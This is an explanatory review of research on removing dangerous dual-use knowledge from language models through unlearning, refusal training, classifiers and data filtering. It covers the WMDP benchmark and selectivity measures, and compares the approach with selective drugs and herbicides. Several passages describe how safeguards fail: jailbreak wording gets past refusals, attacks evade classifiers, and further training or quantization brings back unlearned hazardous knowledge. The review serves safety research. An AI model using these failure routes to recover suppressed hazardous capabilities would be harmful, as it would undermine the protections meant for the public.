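# Removing dangerous capabilities from AI models while sparing related useful skills

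## The problem of removing one ability and keeping its neighbours

Removing a dangerous capability from an AI model means changing the model or its training so that it can no longer help with certain harmful tasks but still helps with everything else. The work mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge collections of text and so gain some competence in almost every subject people write about. Knowledge of a few of those subjects could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so deleting it carelessly also makes the model less useful to biologists and security engineers.

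Vaccine research is the usual example. A developer may want a model that can help a laboratory design and test a vaccine but cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. Both tasks start with the same knowledge of how a virus enters a cell and copies itself, which of its parts the immune system recognises, and how mutations change those parts. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls virology essential for vaccine development and notes that the same knowledge can help someone synthesise pathogens. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to computer security, where the same knowledge helps people protect a system or break into it.

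The dangerous part of a subject may be fairly small. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a 2026 proposal for regulating access to biological data, argues for restricting only a "narrow subset" of newly created data and leaving the rest open, because open data speeds up discovery. A much larger body of adjacent knowledge, meaning benign knowledge close to the target, surrounds any such subset. If the target is pathogen enhancement, adjacent knowledge includes general virology, which vaccine teams use every day.

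### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each layer passes numbers to the next, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm strengthens or weakens connections to improve its performance. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, change with each input. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something, such as the idea of a virus.

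Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model for weeks or months to predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general.

A model learns most of its virology during pretraining, from textbooks, papers and web pages mixed in with the rest of the training data. This knowledge is spread across the values of a great many weights, so there is no separate virology file to delete. Many of those weights also help process text on other subjects.

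Unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or behaviour. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, to erase the influence of specific records. Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify because no list of records contains all of it, so developers work from samples. They collect a forget set, made up of examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. For the vaccine model, the forget set might consist of papers on pathogen enhancement and the retain set of papers on immunology and general virology. An unlearning algorithm then degrades the model's performance on the forget set while trying to preserve it on the retain set. Some topics will appear in neither set. Whether the model keeps them depends on how far the change spreads through the network, and the knowledge closest to what is being removed is most at risk.

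### Four kinds of safeguard

A developer can address a dangerous ability in four ways: unlearning, training the model to refuse, screening requests with a separate program, or keeping the knowledge out of the training data. These methods differ in what they leave in the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removal, which erases an ability, from suppression, which stops a model from showing an ability that its weights still support.

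Refusal training is the most common method. During fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests with refusals as the correct response, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until the model declines such requests in general. This changes the weights, but it mostly changes how the model responds, and the model keeps its knowledge of virology. A user can sometimes still get the answer by finding the right wording, known as a jailbreak. The training can also make the model decline harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and a vaccine researcher is likely to ask many such questions.

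A classifier is a second model that checks the request, the response or both, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. It leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. Filters also protect only a model that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can run it without the filter. In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Roland and colleagues describe both refusals and classifiers as behavioural layers on top of knowledge the model still has.

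Unlearning is supposed to leave weights that no longer support the ability, but the evidence that it does is mixed. The usual check is a relearning test, in which researchers train the model further on related material and see how readily the ability returns. If it returns almost at once, the weights had probably kept most of it. Roland and colleagues applied an unlearning method called MaxEnt to a model with 800 million parameters, targeting domains that included virology and cybersecurity, and then ran a relearning test. The model recovered to nearly the performance of an ordinary model trained on all the data, and they concluded that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge. The result covers one method on a small model, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several other studies in which unlearned material re-emerged.

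The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is data filtering, in which the developer removes the relevant documents before pretraining. In the relearning test by Roland and colleagues, filtered models resisted relearning far better than the model that had undergone unlearning. But filtering can also remove useful abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. This improved safety, but people who study those viruses for medical reasons might want the same predictions.

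Filtering has its own weaknesses. The developer has to find almost every document that contributes to the ability, among trillions of words, and whether a document is harmful often depends on its context. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This is a problem for the vaccine case, where the removal has to be narrow. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a capable model may be able to reconstruct harmful knowledge from benign facts that the filter rightly left in.

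### The WMDP benchmark

To test whether a removal method works, researchers need to measure a model's hazardous knowledge without publishing a collection of hazardous facts. Most of the field uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) along with their own unlearning method. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

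WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, gives the total as 4,157. The maintainers revised the set in April 2024. According to the update notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, they fixed formatting faults and dropped some cybersecurity questions for being too long and some biology questions for having too little dual-use potential. This means that specialists had at first classed some biology questions as hazardous that other specialists thought were benign.

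The questions are based on threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take, and cover knowledge that would be useful along the way. The biology part includes dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons and research on viral vectors (the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into cells). The cybersecurity part follows the stages of an attack, with the greatest weight on finding vulnerabilities. In the chemistry part, 127 of the 408 questions cover general scientific knowledge of the relevant materials.

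Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest is ordinary textbook material, such as the function of mitochondria, which a model should keep. The highest is information that would directly help someone make a weapon. WMDP draws on the middle level, expert knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. Researchers test and remove this level as a proxy, expecting the top level to go with it. The drawback is that in biology the middle level is expert virology, which vaccine developers also use.

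The team immediately excluded any questions that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the whole set against United States export controls. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and later used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the proxy worked well, at least for that model and unlearning method.

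A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to assist an attacker, although after unlearning the knowledge may only be suppressed. A high score does not mean that a model is dangerous, because combining facts into a working sequence of steps is a separate skill. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same warning about its own chemistry results. Some questions are also poor tests of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, reports that three models all chose the right answer to 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third, when shown only the answer options. The study set those questions aside and kept a more robust subset of 868.

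Even with that allowance, capable models now do well on the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 78% to 86% in biology and 65% to 77% in chemistry for four open-weight models. GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 82% and 65%. Anyone can therefore download a model with this level of knowledge, and a classifier run by the developer offers no protection once the model is downloaded.

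### Three goals

*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, lists three goals a developer would ideally achieve: to limit access to dual-use capabilities as precisely as possible, to let trusted users have those capabilities for beneficial purposes, and to do both without affecting the model's performance on any other task.

Each safeguard has trouble with at least one of these requirements. A developer can relax refusals or classifiers for a vetted laboratory, but Anthropic concedes that these safeguards are difficult to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. Filtering the training data gives a model one permanent set of abilities, so a developer who wanted to switch four domains on and off independently would need to train sixteen separate models. Because that is expensive, Roland and colleagues developed GRAM, a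 training method that confines each domain to a removable part of a single network. With unlearning, a company can serve the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest, but the public version must still be good at everything other than the removed abilities.

Unlearning can remove harmless knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge it targets. In "The WMDP Benchmark", unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above chance. But the model's score on the virology questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, also fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, even though those questions test introductory knowledge. The overall MMLU score barely reflected this loss, dropping from 58.1% to 57.1%, while the college biology score fell from 68.1% to 63.2%.

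Li and colleagues attribute this at least partly to their retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and gave the algorithm little indication of which virology to keep. They had collected a set of biology papers for the purpose, but found that their method worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set, because similar material tended to restore the knowledge that had just been removed. They published the papers because better algorithms might be able to use them. Anthropic raises the less hopeful possibility that some dual-use capabilities are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. If the vaccine researcher's skills and the attacker's rest on the same structure inside the network, a developer may be unable to meet all three goals at once.

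## What selectivity means and how it is measured

Selectivity is how much an intervention harms its target compared with what it should spare. Researchers need to quantify it to know whether a developer can remove a model's skill in pathogen enhancement while keeping its skill in vaccine virology. Pharmacologists and weed scientists already quantify selectivity by dividing the dose that harms what should be spared by the dose that has the intended effect.

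### Drugs and herbicides

The usual measure of a drug's selectivity is its therapeutic index. *Bioequivalence, Drugs with Narrow Therapeutic Index and the Phenomenon of Biocreep* defines this as the dose that produces a toxic effect in half the population (TD50) divided by the dose that produces the therapeutic effect in half (ED50). If 10 milligrams of a painkiller works for half of patients and 100 milligrams has a toxic effect in half, its index is 10.

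A larger index means a safer drug. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* uses a closely related ratio, the highest tolerated dose divided by the lowest effective one, and reports that most patients can take a drug with a ratio above 10 without harm or treatment failure. Drugs with a ratio at or below 2 or 3 need careful dosing. Regulators' lists of drugs with a narrow index include the blood thinner warfarin and the heart drug digoxin. United States regulations, as summarised in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, define a narrow index as a median lethal dose less than twice the median effective dose.

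Because the therapeutic index uses medians, it can hide harm to unusually sensitive patients. The selectivity index for herbicides is stricter. It divides the dose that reduces the crop's growth by 10% by the dose that reduces the weed's growth by 90%. In *Bipyrazone*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured it for a new wheat herbicide. One wheat variety lost 10% of its growth at 688.55 grams per hectare, and the weed shepherd's purse lost 90% at 18.66 grams, so the index is about 37.

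The index depends heavily on which effects the researcher picks. If Wang and colleagues had used the doses that halve growth in each plant, about 2,531 grams for the wheat and 4.7 for the weed, the index would have been roughly 540. It also depends on the target. At 20 grams per hectare, the herbicide cut the weight of shepherd's purse by 93% but cut the weight of catchweed bedstraw, another common weed, by only 19%. A selectivity figure therefore describes a particular target, a particular thing to be spared and a chosen level of harm to each.

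### The collateral damage ratio

A developer can make unlearning stronger by using more or larger training steps. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) compares the two harms directly, using a measure called perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that did come next. A model that gives each correct token a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. If unlearning lowers that chance to 1 in 100, perplexity rises to 100.

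The collateral damage ratio is then:

log (perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the evaluated text) ÷ log (perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error per token, which training reduces. The ratio is therefore the error that unlearning added on the evaluated text divided by the error it added on the forget set. A ratio of 0 means unlearning did not damage the evaluated text, 1 means it damaged both equally, and above 1 means it damaged the evaluated text more than the forget set. Lower values are better, unlike in the indices for drugs and herbicides.

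Su and colleagues applied gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning algorithm, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The table, based on their figures, shows the average rise in perplexity, the ratio calculated from it, and the model's accuracy on questions about the same texts.

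| Text | Rise in perplexity | Natural log of rise | Damage ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 1.60 | 1 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.49 times | 1.25 | 0.78 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Distant domains | 2.31 times | 0.84 | 0.52 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

By this measure, other text on the same subject was damaged about 78% as much as the target, and text on unrelated subjects about 52%, which is poor selectivity. These percentages are calculated from averages over many runs, whereas Su and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for each pair of forget set and evaluated text, so the average of their ratios may differ. They also report slightly higher averages elsewhere (5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 times), which would make the figures 81% and 54%.

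Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested the model without showing it the text. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same domain and 2.9 on distant domains. The order is the same as for perplexity, but selectivity looks better because same-domain accuracy fell only about 39% as much as forget-set accuracy, compared with 78% for perplexity. The model still correctly answered more than half of the questions about text it was meant to forget. This check covered only one model and one algorithm, but it suggests that perplexity can overstate how much a model has lost.

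### How far damage spreads

The example comes from a larger experiment in which Su and colleagues sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets, ten for each topic, with 50 passages in each set. With each set, they ran three unlearning algorithms on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The algorithms were gradient ascent; Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget set as answers to avoid; and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after making the unwanted words less likely. They kept the settings fixed, so only the content of the forget set varied within each combination of model and algorithm.

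In all six combinations of model and algorithm, average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the same topic and smallest on other topics, where it was still measurable. Overall damage varied greatly. Gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models. Some topics were more easily damaged than others, and unlearning some forget sets caused wider damage.

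This pattern is discouraging for the vaccine case, because a paper on pathogen enhancement and one on vaccine design may have more in common than two Wikipedia passages on the same broad topic.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They trained three statistical models on features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and similarity of meaning. For topics left out of the training data, the best of the three explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in the damage ratio, depending on the language model and algorithm. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the forget set and the evaluated text in a space that represents meaning. Unlearning did less damage when the two were farther apart.

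A developer could use such predictions to decide which forget sets to examine first, but it is less clear how well they rank the risks. In one analysis, Su and colleagues report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. In another, which used Llama alone, the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.59. Still, some collateral damage seems to depend on how similar two bodies of text are, whichever algorithm the developer chooses.

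### Comparing methods fairly

An unlearning method can look selective simply because it is weak. If it barely affects the forget set, it will probably barely affect anything else, so reporting only that general performance held up makes the method look more precise than it is.

Dividing collateral damage by the amount of forgetting helps, but the ratio becomes unreliable when both are small. Suppose perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 1% on distant text, giving a damage ratio of 0.20. A measurement error that raised the distant-text figure to 2% would roughly double the ratio, to 0.41.

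Selectivity can also change as a method gets stronger. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *FORGETTING THAT STICKS*, tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which initially scored 76.3% on the WMDP biology questions and 60.3% on MMLU. NPO lowered the biology score to 44.3% and MMLU to 56.3%. A variant called SimNPO lowered biology to 25.0%, the level of guessing, but MMLU fell to 29.5%. NPO lowered MMLU far less for each point it took off the biology score, but it left the model well above chance on biology. These figures don't show how far MMLU would have fallen if NPO had lowered the biology score to chance.

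Unlearning methods can be compared fairly by holding performance on the material models should keep constant and measuring how much each model has forgotten. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes blending each model's weights from before and after unlearning until all the models perform equally well on that material. Moving towards the original weights restores general performance but reverses some of the forgetting. *GRU* (2025) uses this approach to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance.

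The alternative is to have each method remove the harmful knowledge to the same degree, then compare the damage to other skills. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, trained a model with each of three methods until a classifier found no harmful answers on the forget set. Before unlearning, the model's answers to harmless questions on nearby subjects averaged 7.3 out of 10 for quality. Afterwards, the average was 3.7 with a version of NPO and 2.3 with a version of gradient ascent. Because all three models had passed the same safety test, this comparison is more informative than one made at arbitrary settings.

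Many studies match neither. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) instead fixes the amount of training, with ten passes through the data for three methods and five for two others that use extra data. This equalises the training effort, but the methods may still produce different amounts of forgetting. Results also depend strongly on settings such as the size of each training step, as *UnlearningSoup* (2026) notes, so a method can score better in an unmatched comparison because someone tuned it better.

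### Testing adjacent knowledge

Matching the methods works only if the test of damage covers the knowledge at risk. Researchers often rely on the overall MMLU score, but it averages dozens of subjects and barely fell in "The WMDP Benchmark" despite the loss of virology knowledge. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it does not show whether a model can still write a coherent answer.

Ko and colleagues looked for what they call knowledge holes, harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They examined a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after applying their unlearning method, RMU. To find questions on adjacent knowledge, they took keywords from biology texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. They then discarded any questions that the forget set could help answer, which left 105.

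The original Zephyr-7B never received the lowest quality score on these questions. The unlearned model received it on 45.7% of them, usually because its text was incomplete or meaningless, although its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. In other tests, the unlearned model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology.

Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would fail, and the unlearned model received the lowest score on 98.7% of the resulting set. Because the search selected for failures, this result shows that such gaps exist but not how often an ordinary user would meet them. When the team repaired the gaps in a model unlearned with a different method, its answers to adjacent questions recovered, but it again gave harmful answers on 10% or 90% of the forget set,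 depending on the training objective.

Some questions do not fit neatly into either set. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but botulinum toxin can also be used as a biological weapon. The paper's benchmark tests this kind of overlap.

In BLUR, Hu and colleagues join a question from the forget set to an unrelated question that the model should still answer. They measure how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remains after unlearning, on a scale from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent on WMDP material, the score was 0.23 when the harmless question was asked alone and 0.06 when it was paired. BLUR gives no paired score for the original model, so some of the drop may come from asking two questions at once.

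In the other test, Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong answer option in an MMLU question with a term that is common in the forget set. Accuracy held up for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but fell from 61% to 50% for RMU. The specialist term disrupted the RMU model even on questions from unrelated subjects such as algebra. Vaccine researchers could hardly avoid such terms in their questions.

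In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) test whether a model can lose the harmful use of a concept and keep the benign one. Their benchmark contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples across 68 concepts, including encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. They first fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs, then tried to unlearn the harmful half. Another language model rated the answers for helpfulness on benign questions and harmfulness on harmful ones. The separation score is the difference between the two ratings.

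RMU, the best of four unlearning methods, reached a separation of 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reference model fine-tuned only on the benign examples scored 0.62. Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness to 0.08, but helpfulness was only 0.22, so it had mostly made the model worse at everything. RMU seemed to work better on larger models. Its separation rose from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

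Kale and Harris also found that separation depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method. Concepts that separated well in one model did not necessarily do so in another. The benchmark excludes extreme topics such as bioterrorism, so it is better evidence about how hard it is to separate two uses of a concept in general than about any particular weapon. Its harmful and benign answers also come from different language models, so an algorithm might partly learn to tell the two writing styles apart.

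### Removal and suppression

Kale and Harris also fine-tuned a model to refuse the harmful requests. It scored 0.43 on Llama, higher than any of the unlearning methods. The comparison is not quite fair, because this model received extra examples of refusals. But it shows that behavioural tests, which measure only answers, can rank refusal training above a method that removes some of the knowledge, even though refusal training merely suppresses an ability.

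Relearning tests try to determine whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models further on harmless text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. In most cases the models' answers became more like those they gave before unlearning, and the shift was generally larger when the new text was closer to the forgotten subject. Since the text did not supply the answers, the models must have kept some of the knowledge.

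When the training text contains the target knowledge, the result is harder to interpret, because a capable model may just be learning it quickly. The test then requires a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, such as the filtered models that Roland and colleagues used.

Relearning tests also need to compare methods at equal levels of forgetting. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, found that a model unlearned in the ordinary way regained half its lost ability within 30 steps of further training. Ronchetti's method, which avoids changing the weights along directions that benign text uses, resisted recovery for all 100 steps of the test. But one version of it lowered the Gemma model's WMDP cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1%, so the model had little lost ability to regain.

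Sadhu and colleagues try to measure removal more directly. They identify the parts of the network that contribute most to answers about the forget set and check how much those contributions change after unlearning. A score near 0 means the original pathway is intact, and a score near 1 means it has largely gone. LUNAR, a method that redirects the model's output, scored 0.04 on WMDP biology, which suggests that it suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it. SimNPO scored 1.43 but also ruined the model's general knowledge, so a high score can reflect widespread damage as well as precise removal.

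### Forgetting after compression

Ordinary compression can also undo some apparent forgetting. Before releasing a model, developers often shrink it through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Using 4 bits per weight allows only 16 values. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the gaps between them are about 16 times as wide as with 8 bits.

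Unlearning typically makes tiny changes to a very large number of weights. Compressing a model by quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If a change is much smaller than the gap between those values, the weight will usually round to the same value as it would have without unlearning. Sadhu and colleagues found that the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap in a common 4-bit format. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that compression could bring back as much as 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

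Their own results are milder. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and 4-bit compression raised it only to 31.0%, so most of the reduction survived. With other methods, some scores fell slightly further after compression and others rose. The largest rise was 13.3 points, for SimNPO on the cybersecurity questions with a Qwen model.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that some methods seemed to withstand compression because they had caused almost no forgetting for it to reverse. Over a broad set of runs, NPO and related methods lowered the score on hazardous questions by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, which is within measurement error.

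Other methods make forgetting more durable. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning method kept hazardous knowledge suppressed at both 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit compression somewhat reduced the model's general performance. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the fragility to solutions in which a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting. Its method is designed to find more stable solutions, and the forgetting survived compression substantially better on a benchmark of books and news articles, with similar general performance.

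## How drugs and herbicides spare the organisms they are meant to protect

Unlearning has to separate two bodies of knowledge inside one network, whereas drugs and herbicides act on separate organisms. They can harm one organism and spare the other only if the two differ in a way that changes the chemical's effect. Adrien Albert's *Selective Toxicity* is the classic textbook on these differences. It covers substances that affect certain cells without harming others, "even when they are close neighbours", including most medicines, fungicides, insecticides and weed killers.

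The book grew out of lectures that Albert, a chemist, gave at University College London in 1948 and 1949. The first edition, in 1951, was very short because scientists then knew little about what makes a substance selective. Doctors were already treating patients with penicillin, so they had selective drugs well before anyone could fully explain why the drugs were selective.

### Albert's three principles

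Albert grouped the causes of selectivity under three principles: differences in distribution, in biochemistry and in cell structure.

Distribution concerns where the chemical ends up. Albert (1973), in *Differences in distribution*, calls the cells to be spared "economic" and those to be harmed "uneconomic". A chemical can be toxic to both and still be selective if only the uneconomic cells accumulate it.

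Biochemical selectivity depends on what happens inside the cell. One organism may rely on an enzyme that the other lacks, or both may have the enzyme in slightly different forms. (An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and many drugs work by blocking one.)

The third principle covers differences in the size and construction of cells and organisms. Albert (1985), in *Comparative cytology*, notes that the average insect is about a thousand times smaller than the average mammal, and the average bacterium about a thousand times smaller again. Cells also differ in their parts. For example, bacterial and plant cells have walls that animal cells lack.

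The principles overlap. An organism without a cell wall differs in structure, but it also lacks the enzymes that build the wall, which is a difference in biochemistry.

### Penicillin and the sulfonamides

Penicillin targets the bacterial cell wall, a structure that human cells do not have. In most bacteria, the wall is made of peptidoglycan, a mesh of sugar chains joined by short chains of amino acids. The mesh stops the bacterium from bursting under its high internal pressure. As the bacterium grows, it has to keep opening the mesh to add new material. Penicillin binds to the enzymes that join the chains and stops them from working, so the wall weakens until the cell bursts.

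Human cells have neither peptidoglycan nor these enzymes, so doctors can give penicillin in doses far above what it takes to kill the bacteria. Some patients are allergic to penicillin, but this is an immune reaction to the drug and is unrelated to the bacterial wall.

*Carbonic Anhydrases*, a review of possible drug targets in the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, describes an enzyme found only in the microbe as the best kind of target and gives peptidoglycan synthesis as an example. It adds that such targets are uncommon because most of the important metabolic pathways are similar in all organisms.

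Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by chance in 1928, when a mould contaminated a culture plate and killed the bacteria around it. Biochemists worked out its effect on the bacterial cell wall decades later.

The sulfonamides, an older group of antibacterial drugs, also have a target that humans lack. All cells need folate, a B vitamin, to make DNA. Humans get it from food, but most bacteria have to make their own. Fernández-Villa, Aguilar and Rojo (2019), in *Folic Acid Antagonists*, explain that sulfonamides block dihydropteroate synthase, an enzyme that bacteria use to make folate. The drug occupies the pocket that normally holds PABA, one of the raw materials. The bacteria cannot absorb folate from their surroundings, so they run out of thymine, a component of DNA, and die.

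Sulfonamides came from testing chemicals on infected animals. Gerhard Domagk demonstrated their antibacterial effect in 1932, and several years later researchers worked out that the drugs compete with PABA.

### Trimethoprim and dihydrofolate reductase

Trimethoprim blocks dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that converts folate into tetrahydrofolate, the form that cells use to make DNA. Bacteria and humans both need this enzyme, although bacteria make their own folate and humans get it from food. Trimethoprim is selective because it binds to the bacterial enzyme much more tightly than to the human one.

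Biochemists measure how tightly a drug binds an enzyme with the inhibition constant, the concentration of drug that would occupy half of the enzyme molecules if nothing else were competing for the same site. A lower constant means tighter binding. Trimethoprim's constant for the enzyme from *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is 1.32 nanomolar, or about 0.4 micrograms per litre. According to *Radiochemical Approaches to Imaging Bacterial Infections*, the drug's affinity for the bacterial enzyme is 1,000 to 10,000 times its affinity for the human one. These figures imply a constant of very roughly 1,300 to 13,000 nanomolar for the human enzyme.

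The share of enzyme that a drug occupies is its concentration divided by the sum of that concentration and the inhibition constant. At 100 nanomolar, trimethoprim would occupy about 99% of the *E. coli* enzyme (100 ÷ 101.32) and between 1% and 7% of the human enzyme. These figures are idealised because folate competes for the site in a living cell, but they illustrate how a difference in binding leaves a wide range of useful doses.

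The difference in shape behind this is tiny. Matthews, Bolin and colleagues (1985), in *Dihydrofolate reductase. The stereochemistry of inhibitor selectivity*, used X-rays to map the positions of atoms in the enzyme from chickens, their example of a vertebrate, and compared it with the enzyme from *E. coli*. The two sides of the cleft where the drug binds are 1.5 to 2 ångströms further apart in the chicken enzyme, a difference of about the width of an atom.

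Trimethoprim forms a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between molecules, with the backbone of the *E. coli* enzyme. It cannot form this bond in the chicken enzyme, which Matthews and colleagues consider the main reason it binds less tightly there. A companion study, *Refined crystal structures of Escherichia coli and chicken liver dihydrofolate reductase*, found that part of the drug also sits about one ångström closer to a neighbouring section of the chicken protein.

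Whether a drug inhibits one enzyme and spares another depends on the small part of each enzyme that touches the drug, so the overall similarity of the two enzymes is a poor guide. In his Nobel lecture, *Selective Inhibitors of Dihydrofolate Reductase*, Hitchings (1988), who helped develop the antibacterial drug trimethoprim, reports that the bacterial and mammalian enzymes match at only about 30% of their positions, although they fold into similar shapes. But the enzymes of two bacterial species can differ just as much from each other, and trimethoprim works against many species.

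Selectivity also depends on the drug. PDB-101, an educational website about protein structures, compares three drugs that block this enzyme. Trimethoprim works against bacteria, pyrimethamine against the single-celled parasites that cause malaria, and methotrexate against mammalian cells, so it is used to treat cancer. Methotrexate closely resembles folate and fills more of the cleft than trimethoprim does. Every version of the enzyme has to bind folate, so methotrexate blocks them all with little selectivity.

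Methotrexate is nevertheless of little use as an antibiotic because, as Fernández-Villa and colleagues note, drugs of this type carry too much negative charge to pass through bacterial membranes. Human cells do take it in, and Hitchings attributes its usefulness against cancer mainly to differences between cells in how they absorb, modify and expel it.

### How trimethoprim was found

Trimethoprim was developed through a combination of theory and screening, or testing many compounds to see what they do. The Science History Institute's *George Hitchings and Gertrude Elion* says that Hitchings wanted a more rational method than trial and error. He planned to look for differences in how human cells, cancer cells, bacteria and other microbes make DNA and RNA, and to develop drugs that exploited those differences.

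Hitchings's group at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome began by making chemicals that resembled the building blocks of DNA. They tested these on a harmless bacterium, *Lactobacillus casei*, then on bacteria that cause disease, and checked for toxicity in growing rats. By 1947 they believed they had useful drugs but did not yet know which diseases the drugs would treat.

A small amount of one of the drugs stopped another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecium*, from growing on folic acid. When the researchers supplied a form of tetrahydrofolate instead, stopping the bacteria took 500 to 1,000 times as much of the drug. Tetrahydrofolate evidently protected the bacteria, so the drug had to be blocking its production from folate. Nobody had yet identified the enzyme that carries out this conversion.

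By 1950 the group had concluded that this enzyme differed between species, and that a drug could be selective by binding tightly to one version and loosely to another. They confirmed this later, when they could isolate the enzymes and compare them directly.

Design based on the enzyme's structure came later still. A positively charged part of the *E. coli* enzyme lay close to the bound trimethoprim, so Lee Kuyper attached a negatively charged chain to the drug to reach it. The best version had an inhibition constant of 0.024 nanomolar and bound the enzyme 55 times as tightly as trimethoprim. It would be more selective than trimethoprim only if binding to the human enzyme improved by less.

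Hitchings described the early studies as "untargeted" and thought this approach more fruitful than narrow targeting. Still, the group had chosen a pathway that was likely to matter and tested for harm to mammals from the start.

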